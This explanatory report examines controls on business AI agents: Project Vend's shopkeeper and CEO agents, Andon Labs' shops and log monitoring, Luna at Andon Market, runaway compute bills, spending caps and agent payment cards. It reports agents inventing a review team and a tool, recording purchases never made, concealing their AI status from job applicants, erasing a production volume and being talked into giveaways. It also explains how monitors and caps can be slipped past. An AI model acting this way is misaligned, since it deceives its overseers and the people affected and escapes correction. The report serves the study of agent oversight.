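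AWS offers a simpler version called deletion protection, a setting that somebody must switch off before they can delete a database. Grigorev has now turned it on in both AWS and Terraform. He acknowledges that a command can still switch it off, so an agent can get around it if the agent's credential permits that command.

Confirmation is awkward for companies whose scripts create and delete resources many times a day, because the scripts would stop and wait for someone to answer, possibly in the middle of the night. Requiring confirmation only for production databases would avoid most of these interruptions.

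Railway's own agent, which customers use through its website, already holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. In May 2026, a customer with no backup reported that the agent had responded to a crashed database by erasing the volume and creating a new one (danniel-porto, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, 2026). Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both changes marked as discarded, and that Railway had therefore never applied them.

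## Anthropic's and Andon Labs' shops run by AI agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, have had AI agents running shops since early 2025. Unlike the coding agents at Amazon, PocketOS and Replit, which each did their damage during a single job, an agent that runs a shop works continuously for months. It sets prices, answers customers and orders stock, and most of its mistakes are too small to make anyone stop it.

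Anthropic and Andon Labs called their first experiment Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The shopkeeper was Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The plan was only a written policy, since Claudius could still issue a code whenever somebody asked for one.

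### A shopkeeper that could not pay

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with better results. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. The agent had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic kept changing the models, instructions and tools during the same months, so it is hard to say how much each helped.

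Claudius could find a supplier and read the price and delivery date, but Anthropic deliberately gave it no tool for completing a purchase, so a person had to check every order. This is the simplest kind of enforced control, because a model cannot use a tool that the harness does not offer.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an incident that shows the value of that check. Andon Labs ran seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, and its software identified Slack users to the agents only by name. Pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The company lost nothing because a person still had to make the final purchase and did not.

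A check on purchases does not stop an agent from losing money in other ways. During a "happy hour" promotion, another vending agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Nobody had to approve the deal because the agent wasn't buying anything. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. The loss was mostly on paper, and the agent cancelled the happy-hour orders after someone questioned whether the shop could afford them.

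Project Vend had a similar near miss. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. A person checking purchases might not have seen the contract until the shop bought the onions in January.

### The AI manager

By then Claudius had a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, which had also been enthusiastic about the onions. Anthropic had created this "CEO" to put pressure on Claudius and stop it giving so much away. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it. In one message, Seymour Cash said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could fall below a 50% margin.

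After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

Refunds can easily cost more than the discounts they replace. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, whereas a full refund costs it $10. Anthropic gave the changes as proportions, so the net effect in dollars is unclear. However, Anthropic thought the business might have started making money in spite of its CEO. The margin rule applied to prices, which refunds do not change. The approval rule did cover refunds, but it achieved little because the approver was also generous.

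Claudius, the shopkeeper, and Seymour Cash, its manager, ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that much of the trouble came from training the model to be helpful, which led both agents to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Making one copy the chief executive changed its instructions but not its training. Seymour Cash also learned about each case from Claudius, so if a customer's complaint had persuaded Claudius, Seymour Cash would read a sympathetic summary of it and was likely to be persuaded for the same reasons.

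Suppose a shopkeeper agent and its supervisor would each wrongly approve one request in ten. If their errors are independent, only one request in a hundred is wrongly granted. If the same arguments fool both, the rate stays at one in ten, and the company is paying to run two agents. Real pairs will fall somewhere in between. Seymour Cash's refusals show that it did not simply share Claudius's judgement.

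Two agents can also make each other worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been exchanging messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs reports that in a shop with a CEO agent, staff were slow to pay some refunds, which they handled by hand, and the CEO agent responded with a long series of messages, notes and tasks about a "nuclear" payment crisis. But over several months, Andon Labs saw no worker agent try to overrule or get round its CEO.

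One model can usefully check another when its job is narrower. The checking model in Claude Code's auto mode, which caught most dangerous commands, only has to decide whether an action should run. Seymour Cash had to raise sales and keep customers happy while deciding what the shop could afford to give away. Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, and partly credits the clear separation between Clothius's role and Claudius's.

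### Procedures that use a tool

Requiring Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, it answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, its prompt included an instruction to check both with its research tools before replying. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Anthropic said it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

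A written rule such as "quote realistic prices" does not include actual costs, so a model trying to follow it can still quote a price for a tungsten cube that only sounds plausible. Under the procedure, the model first calls a search tool. The harness adds the result to the model's input, for example a supplier's price of $60 and a nine-day delivery time, so the model has the real cost when it writes its quote. A tool call can supply the kind of facts that Wu and Gong's office agents lacked. It also leaves a log entry, so a reviewer can see whether Claudius looked up the price, whereas they cannot see whether it took a general rule into account.

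Anthropic described this as "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but the requirement was in a prompt, so the agent could have skipped it. To enforce it, Anthropic would need software that blocks a quote unless the agent has recently looked up the supplier's price. The same software could also block any quote below cost, which would have prevented the losses on tungsten cubes. However, that rule would also stop the shop from selling day-old sandwiches below cost, unless someone wrote an exception.

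### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop with fewer restrictions. The boutique, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, sells candles, books, games and prints. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop using email, the telephone and security cameras.

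Luna could buy things without asking. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name 13 days after the opening, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human had approved beforehand. An agent's description of its own autonomy is weak evidence, but Luna's purchases suggest that nobody was checking its orders closely. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on the shop floor. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported another excessive order within weeks of the opening.

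The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in TIME magazine. Part of the $38,814 presumably went on fitting out and stocking the shop, so it is not all a trading loss. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, but the shop had made none by August. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported at the opening that Luna's makers thought the forecast unlikely.

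A total budget limits how much an agent can lose but allows any needless order that fits within it. If Luna had needed approval for unusually large quantities, somebody would probably have questioned the toilet covers. An agent could still buy too many candles under that rule if it bought them one box at a time.

Some of Luna's failures involved what it told or did not tell people. It interviewed job applicants by telephone and sometimes told them it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The day after the shop opened, Luna lost track of the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

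Giving the agent so much authority also left its staff with too little authority. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. After about two weeks of emails, broken payment links and contradictory instructions, they received two broken mugs.

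### The attendance policy

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. TechFeed, a Japanese news service summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. On one day when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

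Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), someone at the company eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a formal warning, as its own policy required. Andon Labs staff then told Luna they had already spoken to the employee several times without success, and Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs, which legally employs all the shop's workers, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

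Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but people prompted Luna's decision, supplied a missing fact, reviewed the decision and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought Luna seemed to have been led to it.

It is also unclear whether the dismissal followed the handbook. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months, while the Chinese summary describes in-person conversations held by Andon Labs staff. If none of these was a formal written warning, Luna and Andon Labs skipped a step in the policy they had just recovered.

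The lapse was unfair to the employee too. Luna had told staff not to worry too much about being late, so the employee had some reason to think the handbook no longer applied. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said a human manager would have fired this person much earlier. A human manager might also have given a clear warning after the third late arrival, when the employee could still have kept the job by turning up on time.

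Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. The Star reports that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web reports that it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's decision was delayed by weeks because it didn't look up the policy, which it had little trouble applying once it had the text.

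### What months of operation add

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. A shop's emails, orders and conversations with staff soon exceed that limit, so the harness has to leave out or shorten older material. Claudius had a note-taking tool because the full history of even a small fridge shop would not have fitted. A note affects the agent's next action only if the agent or the harness puts it back into the model's input.

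Luna's handbook evidently still existed, since a search found it. But Luna had to look for it, and replying to a late employee's apology doesn't require a search, because the model can write a kind reply from the message alone. The next time the employee is late, the recent history contains a friendly exchange about lateness and no policy, which makes another friendly reply more likely.

Andon Labs could have put the attendance rules in Luna's system prompt, which the model receives every time it runs. That works for a few important rules, but with a whole handbook the company would pay to process the same text thousands of times, and Anthropic warns that agents follow long instruction files less reliably.

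A better solution for attendance would be a small program that compares each arrival with the rota. At the third late arrival in 30 days, it would send Luna the relevant paragraph of the handbook and create a task that stays open until someone issues the warning or records an excuse. Luna could still decide what to write, but enforcing the policy would no longer depend on the agent remembering it. The program would need reliable arrival times, for example from employees signing in at the till, because Luna's own records missed eleven of the late arrivals.

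Those missing records show how small errors build up. If Luna had later counted its notes to judge whether the employee was improving, it would have found six late arrivals instead of 17. An agent that makes 40 decisions a day and gets 99% of them right will still make about 12 mistakes a month, and some of them will end up in notes that it later treats as facts.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a job in which another agent's notes did not match what it had bought. Andon Labs had asked the agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for people attending a Fortune conference, and about 25 of the magazine's journalists sent it requests at once. Vendo lost track of several orders and noted that it had bought items when it had not. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies only just arrived in time. A person would have had to check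 the purchase records, not just Vendo's notes, to see that the work had not been done.

### How Andon Labs monitors its agents

Andon Labs described its monitoring methods in August 2025, when it was running the seven vending machines. Its staff could read almost every conversation with a customer, but not all the tool calls and messages between agents, so it used other models as "oversight agents" to check those. While the shops were running, each oversight agent read a short stretch of the record and reported anything clearly harmful. The stretches overlapped so that related messages were less likely to be separated. Staff also occasionally gave a reasoning model much longer stretches of the logs and asked it to look for misbehaviour that developed slowly.

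Each agent also receives a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. It can write notes that Andon Labs tells it nobody else can see, although staff and oversight agents read them. The notes may reveal things that the agent would not write to a customer, but this will stop working if models learn that the notes are not private, and Andon Labs has published that fact.

Reading short stretches is cheaper, but Andon Labs acknowledges that an oversight agent often cannot tell whether a statement is true, because the facts are elsewhere in the record. A problem like the lateness at Andon Market would be hard to spot for the same reason. One stretch might contain a late arrival and a polite reply, and neither would look obviously wrong. The slower review of long stretches is more likely to find the pattern, but several more shifts may have passed by then.

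Asking the agent about its controls is no substitute for monitoring. When Petersson asked one vending agent who made sure its prices were fair, it said that a pricing and finance team had at least two people review every change, and that the process was regularly audited. It gave four names when asked, but the team did not exist. That agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small model, but an agent running on the much stronger GPT-5 also made things up. It invented a purchasing tool and kept defending the story when an Andon Labs employee challenged it.

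Both companies have a stake in these experiments. Anthropic makes the models, and Andon Labs is trying to build organisations that run without human supervision. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, says that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", yet a human check stopped the $5 MacBooks, and people reviewed the dismissal at Andon Market. Barmann regards the shop largely as marketing. A spectacular mistake attracts as much attention as a success, so the failures the companies publish are not necessarily typical.

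Employees at AI companies tried to trick the vending agents several times a day, which is unusual for a shop. But Andon Labs staff also regularly stepped in to help, so the agents may look more capable than they would have been alone. The case of one shop and one late employee shows that an agent can write a clear policy and then fail to apply it for weeks, but not how often that happens. Andon Labs could learn more by replaying the 23 shifts many times without the reminder, with the handbook sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes only in memory, and counting how often the third late arrival leads to a warning.

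## Uber's cap on AI usage and the problem of runaway compute bills

The cost of running agents can get out of hand even when every agent does what its user asked. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to reports cited by Angelo (2026) in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. The company had encouraged employees to use the tools and ranked teams by total usage on an internal leaderboard. It has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool.

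### Why agents are expensive to run

Providers charge for both the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 model tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more. Over 50 steps the model reads 2.95 million tokens, and over 100 steps it reads 10.9 million, more than three and a half times as many. Many providers discount text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of this repetition but does not remove it.

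Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. A problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens on average as a conversation about code, and input tokens made up most of the cost. The costliest run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but could use up to 30 times as many. Accuracy levelled off at moderate cost, and in the expensive runs agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

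Neither people nor models could predict token usage well. Of the problems that experts expected to take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked models to forecast their own usage, the forecasts were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual usage was 0.39 at best. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on problems that all of them solved. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a problem they can't solve and stop.

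AI agents can run up a large bill even when they work as intended. Tom's Hardware reported that Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran up a $1.3 million bill in 30 days, which OpenAI paid. His team of three had about 100 coding agents reviewing code and sorting bug reports. The agents made 7.6 million requests, at an average cost of about 17 cents each.

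### Uber's budget and its cap

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that Uber would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The budget was in effect a written policy, because employees could keep using the tools as the money ran out. The leaderboard also rewarded high usage, so a team that found a cheaper way to do the same work could have dropped in the ranking.

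Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet." Angelo cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running advanced models will cost AI firms 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. But Gartner does not expect companies' bills to fall as much, because agents use far more tokens per task and providers will keep part of the savings.

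The cap applies to all employees, but only to agentic coding software such as Cursor and Claude Code, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Each tool has a separate allowance. Willison calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. He thought the limit was sensible. His own heavy use, worth about $1,000 a month with each of two providers, would have been within it.

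A per-tool cap does not set a fixed limit on total spending. An engineer with three tools can spend $4,500 a month, and a thousand engineers with two tools each can spend $3 million a month without anyone exceeding a limit. Someone who reaches the limit in Cursor can switch to Claude Code, possibly using the same model. The cap also does not cover agents that run in other software or on the company's own account with a provider. Because the cap is monthly, an agent left running overnight could use up an engineer's allowance for that tool by morning.

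A cap like this needs a way to grant exceptions. An engineer moving a large, old system to a new programming language might have good reason to spend $5,000 in one month. If a manager can approve a fixed extra amount with an end date, unusually expensive work can still go ahead after review. But the engineer may switch to a personal account if approval takes a week, and the company can't see the cost or the data the agent reads there.

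Automatic exceptions defeat the purpose of a spending cap. Fortune (2026) describes how Jenkins, an executive at the software company Maxio, paid for his AI sessions from a prepaid balance. A prepaid balance normally works as a hard cap, but Jenkins had set his to add another $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out, and he didn't think about it again until he saw the total.

### The accounting agent that spent $50,000

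Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes a much faster loss caused by an AI agent at a global financial-services provider. Nobody had attacked the agent, although much of the report concerns attackers, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the company assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change internal billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null, a database entry that normally stands for a missing value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000, and disrupting live business transactions.

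That comes to about $3.33 a call, at a rate of at least 250 calls and $833 a minute. The average call cost almost 20 times as much as one of Steinberger's requests, so the agent was probably sending very long inputs or using other costly services. Many calls probably overlapped, since the agent made more than four a second.

At that rate, the agent would spend about $12,500 more if a billing alert arrived 15 minutes late, and someone would still have to read the alert and stop the agent. Real alerts can arrive much later, because Amazon's budget tools rely on billing data that can lag behind actual use by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The ledger agent could have finished its loop almost a day before such an alert went out.

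InfoQ reports that in May 2026 a person gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers, then repeatedly reran its setup and created duplicates. Its operator noticed a day later, when a $6,531.30 charge appeared on their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

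AWS logs the start of a new server within minutes, but the cost shows up much later. A company can get a faster warning by setting alerts on the agent's actions instead of its spending. It can also forbid the agent's account from starting large servers, so that AWS refuses the request and the delay in the billing data doesn't matter.

A budget alone offers little protection. Jesse Davies, a consultant in Australia, had set a budget of about $7 on Google Cloud and woke up to a bill of about $18,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. An attacker had used an exposed key to send more than 60,000 requests and also got past a $1,400 spending cap.

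### How a hard cap works

A hard cap has to act before each call, because the provider charges for any call it processes. Suppose an agent has $10 left, and a gateway holds the credential for a model that costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The agent's next request contains a million tokens, which will cost $5. The length of the answer is unknown, but the request limits it to 120,000 tokens, which would cost at most $3. The gateway therefore estimates a maximum cost of $8.

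The gateway reserves the $8, which leaves $2 available, and sends the request to the provider. The answer is only 20,000 tokens long, so the call costs $5.50. The gateway records the $5.50 and releases the other $2.50, which leaves the agent with $4.50. If the agent then proposes another call that could cost $8, the gateway refuses it without contacting the provider.

The gateway needs the reservation when calls overlap. If an agent makes one call at a time, comparing each estimate with the remaining money is enough. But suppose two agents share the $10 and each proposes an $8 call at the same moment. Without a reservation, the gateway checks both calls against the same $10 and allows both, because the provider has not yet reported a cost for the first. If both calls cost the full $8, the agents spend $16. With a reservation, only $2 is left for the second call, so the gateway refuses it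 or makes it wait. The gateway has to check and reserve in a single step, or the two checks could both happen before either reservation.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this problem with several agents sharing a budget. When the agents spent without coordination, they exceeded the limit in all 30 trials. They never exceeded it in three versions that coordinated spending, including one with an ordinary counter that only one agent could use at a time. For a single agent, four lines of code were enough. Khan also collected 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets, and found this kind of conflict in 11 cases in the wider catalogue. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs across products but not how common it is.

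Sometimes the gateway cannot determine what a call cost, for example when the connection fails before the answer arrives. *Agent libOS*, a 2026 design for software that runs agents, releases the reservation if the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. This may stop an agent too early, but it avoids letting the agent spend the same money twice.

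Cautious estimates can block calls that an agent has enough budget to make. Khan's standard method reserved four to six times what calls cost, so a gateway using it could refuse a $2 call to an agent with $8 left. A more exact token count brought the reservation close to the real cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. Some models also produce hidden reasoning, which the provider charges for but the limit on the answer's length does not cover, so the company also needs to use the provider's limit on reasoning.

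Agents that delegate work can also overspend if each helper starts with a fresh budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, deducts a helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that created it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper. The next version fixed this.

The cap also has to cover every account an agent can charge. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that an agent reached the limit of one plan and continued through a separately billed service. The user said spending that month reached $812.47, above the configured limit of $600.

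### Limits per call, task, agent and month

The size of the loss depends heavily on what the cap applies to. The table shows how four hard caps would have affected the accounting agent. It assumes that the agent made a steady 250 calls a minute at $3.33 each, that all the calls belonged to one task, and that nothing else drew on the same budget.

| Hard cap | Calls before the cap stops the agent | Time |
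|---|---:|---:|
| $5 per call | No stop | No stop |
| $50 per task | 15 | 4 seconds |
| $500 per agent per day | 150 | 36 seconds |
| $20,000 per month for the company | 6,000 | 24 minutes |

A limit per call catches one enormous request but not thousands of ordinary ones. A limit per task stops a loop soonest, but it is hard to set because the cost of a task varies widely. A limit of twice the usual cost would interrupt some agents that were about to finish. A limit of five or ten times would probably lose little useful work, at least in coding, because the most expensive runs were no more accurate. OpenAI's coding tool Codex lets users set a token limit that all the agent threads on a task share, according to Vaughan (2026), so splitting the work among more threads does not raise the limit.

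An agent might also restart the same failing task repeatedly, staying within the task limit each time. A daily limit on the agent catches this, although one bad task can use up the day's budget for the agent's other tasks. A monthly limit protects the company from the combined cost of many agents that each stay within their own limits. It is much too slow to stop a single agent repeating a task, and once spending reaches it, every agent on the budget stops.

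Churchill recommends limiting the rate of calls as well as the total cost. At 20 calls a minute, the accounting agent could have spent at most about $4,000 in an hour, and staff would have had more time to notice. Churchill also argues that an agent should stop and ask for help when it meets an error it cannot resolve. The harness can enforce a simple version of this by ending the task when, for example, the same tool fails three times on the same record. That would have stopped the loop after the agent had spent a few dollars, and nobody would have needed to estimate the job's cost.

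### Work stopped halfway

A hard cap can stop an agent partway through a task. An accounting agent, for example, might have taken a payment out of one account but not yet added it to another. The company can prevent this by having the database apply both changes or neither. That does not undo emails already sent or orders already placed, and the company still has to pay for the unfinished work.

The harness can reserve part of the budget for wrapping up. With a $50 limit, it could end normal work at $45 and have the agent use the remaining $5 to save its results and list what is left to do. Telling the agent to finish within budget would be less reliable, because it may misjudge how much it is about to spend. If the agent saves nothing, whoever continues the task may have to pay for a new run to read the same files again.

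Someone then has to decide whether to pay for more. A manager who has already spent $50 may find it hard to refuse another $10, especially if the agent predicts that this will be enough. Models tend to underestimate their costs, so an independent forecast would help. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method that updates its estimate of the remaining tokens as an agent works and gives a range instead of a single number. If the forecast rises to $200 when the agent has spent only $10, the manager can stop the task or narrow it before spending much more.

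### How many companies can stop the spending

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked 107 enterprises how they control what their agents spend. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 30% relied on caps or throttling built into their AI platforms, and 25% had built their own gateways. Another quarter sent work to cheaper models. The remaining 21% only monitored spending afterwards and could not stop an agent in real time. That share differed little by size, at 18% of enterprises with at least 10,000 employees and 23% of smaller ones.

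The figures are a rough guide. The 21% is about 22 companies, and even with a random sample the true share could easily be from 13% to 29%. Plumb says little about how VentureBeat chose the respondents. The answers add up to about 100%, so each company apparently named one main method, and some of those that use cheaper models may also have caps. If none do, the share that cannot stop a runaway agent is closer to half, because a cheaper model lowers the cost of each call in a loop but does not end the loop.

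The 30% with built-in controls may also be less protected than they think, because throttling only slows spending and some platforms' budget settings only send alerts. A company can check whether its limit stops spending by giving a test agent a $1 limit and a task that costs more.

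## Company cards and payment protocols for agents

Caps on compute limit what a company pays to run an agent, but an agent that buys supplies or books flights also spends money at other businesses, usually by card. In Project Vend, a person completed every purchase for the agent. Other companies wanted agents that could pay without waiting for a person. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that customers of Mercury, a US company that provides accounts and cards to businesses, had already been giving agents its ordinary virtual cards (card numbers without a plastic card), according to Mercury's head.

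An agent that uses an employee's card can spend as much as the employee can. Its purchases appear on the same statement as the employee's, so an accountant may not be able to tell who bought what. The quickest way to stop the agent is to block a card that the employee also needs. If the agent has its own card, the company can set a limit that suits the agent's task, see its purchases separately and freeze the card without inconveniencing the employee.

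### Mercury's agent cards

Mercury launched a card for AI agents in August 2026. Mercury's *Agent cards* explains that a person creates the card in the app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly spending limit. The agent then requests the card number, expiry date and security code through Mercury's API and enters them at a shop's checkout, without anyone having to approve the purchase.

Through the API, an agent can create an ordinary virtual card but cannot read its number. It can read the number of an agent card assigned to it, but it cannot create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. A malfunctioning agent therefore cannot get more money by creating cards. In *Vault API*, Mercury's announcement of the feature, Mason says the aim is to limit a company's exposure to the cards it has handed over. A company that gives its agents three cards with limits of $1,000 a month each should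 have at most $3,000 a month at risk.

Once the agent has the card number, Mercury no longer controls where the number goes, because it passes into the agent's software and possibly to the company that provides the model. Mercury lets customers restrict which internet addresses can request card details, but this does not prevent the use of a number that has already leaked. Cards from Ramp, a competitor, protect better against this misuse. According to Ramp's *Agent cards*, the agent gets a new number for each purchase. The number works with one merchant, up to the requested amount, and expires after its first use or after 12 hours.

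Mercury lists no limit per transaction for agent cards, so an agent allowed $2,000 a month could spend it all in one purchase. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that can have a limit per transaction and be restricted to certain types of business, such as airlines and hotels. Mercury's *Adding a merchant lock* says that a customer can permanently restrict a virtual card to a single merchant.

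Mercury's *Changing card limits* describes several ways a merchant can charge more than a card's limit. A subscription the customer has already authorised can continue after the customer lowers the limit. Some merchants can reuse an earlier authorisation to push a charge through. On debit cards, a merchant can also raise the final amount by up to 20%, so a $500 authorisation can become a $600 charge. Mercury nevertheless tells customers that an agent can never spend above its card's limit, which may be true of what the agent itself does.

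Mercury's monthly limits restart at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so an agent with a $2,000 limit could spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, before anyone had looked at the first purchases.

### The APEX experiment

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tests how spending limits affect a program that pays for data. When the program requests data from the researchers' server, the server replies with a price. The program pays, receives a single-use access token, and repeats its request with the token. When the spending policy is on, the payment software refuses any payment above $10 and any payment that would take the day's total above $100.

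A script ran six scenarios twice on each of three versions of the system: one that gave the data away, one that charged for it without a spending policy, and one that charged for it and applied the policy. The free version answered every request, including the attacks. The table shows the results for the two versions that charged.

| Scenario | Success without policy | Success with policy | Spending without policy | Spending with policy |
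|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary requests | 100% | 50% | $200 | $100 |
| Deliberate overspending | 100% | 67% | $150 | $100 |
| Attack with used tokens | 0% | 0% | $100 | $100 |
| Attack with invalid tokens | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Tokens used after a short wait | 100% | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment requests | 100% | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| All scenarios | 66.7% | 52.8% | $550 | $400 |

The policy cut spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400. The saving depended on how many requests the script sent. In the ordinary scenario, the budget ran out after ten requests, and the script sent 20. If it had sent 40, the overall saving would have been about 47%, and if no scenario had gone beyond ten requests, the policy would have saved nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the limit works, but a company cannot use it to estimate how much a limit would save.

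The 52.8% success rate sounds poor because it counts correct refusals as failures. A request succeeds only if the server delivers the data, so the rate falls even when the policy blocks a request it was meant to block. Uddin and colleagues describe the figure as the success rate for legitimate requests, but it is the average of all six scenarios, including two attacks that a secure system should always refuse. Refusing those two attacks limits the average to 66.7%, even without a spending policy. The rate is also a weak measure of quality, because a faulty system that refused good requests at random could score 52.8% too.

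Charging and checking took little time. An ordinary request averaged about 87 milliseconds, compared with about 8 in the free version. The server rejected all 20 already-used tokens and all 20 invalid ones. However, the expiry test didn't show whether the server would reject an expired token, because the tokens were valid for 300 seconds and the script waited only two seconds before using them.

The payments were simulated and ran through one server, with no bank, refunds or disputes. A script made the requests, so no model chose what to buy. The most important limitation for a company that wants to give an agent a card is that the policy checked only the price and the running total, so it would have approved a useless $9 purchase.

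### A renewal within every limit

In the example from OpenAI described earlier, an invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription. Suppose the agent's card has limits of $500 per transaction and $2,000 per month, and works only with approved vendors, including the document-signing company. The renewal costs $300, and the agent has already spent $1,200 this month.

The agent enters its card number on the vendor's website and accepts the terms. The vendor requests $300 through the card network, and the card issuer checks the request. The amount is below $500, the month's total would be $1,500, and the vendor is on the list. The issuer approves the payment within seconds.

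All the controls have worked, but the company now has a contract that nobody authorised. If the terms require 12 monthly payments, the agent has committed the company to $3,600, which is more than the agent's monthly limit. The issuer never checks the total because it sees only one $300 charge at a time, and each later charge will probably pass too.

Tighter limits would not fix this. A limit of $250 per transaction would stop the renewal, but also an ordinary $300 invoice. Removing the vendor from the approved list would block legitimate payments to it. Freezing the card afterwards may stop further payments, but it does not cancel the contract. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* says that its agent cards do not support subscriptions or other charges to a stored card, so a vendor could not keep charging one every month, though it could still bill the company.

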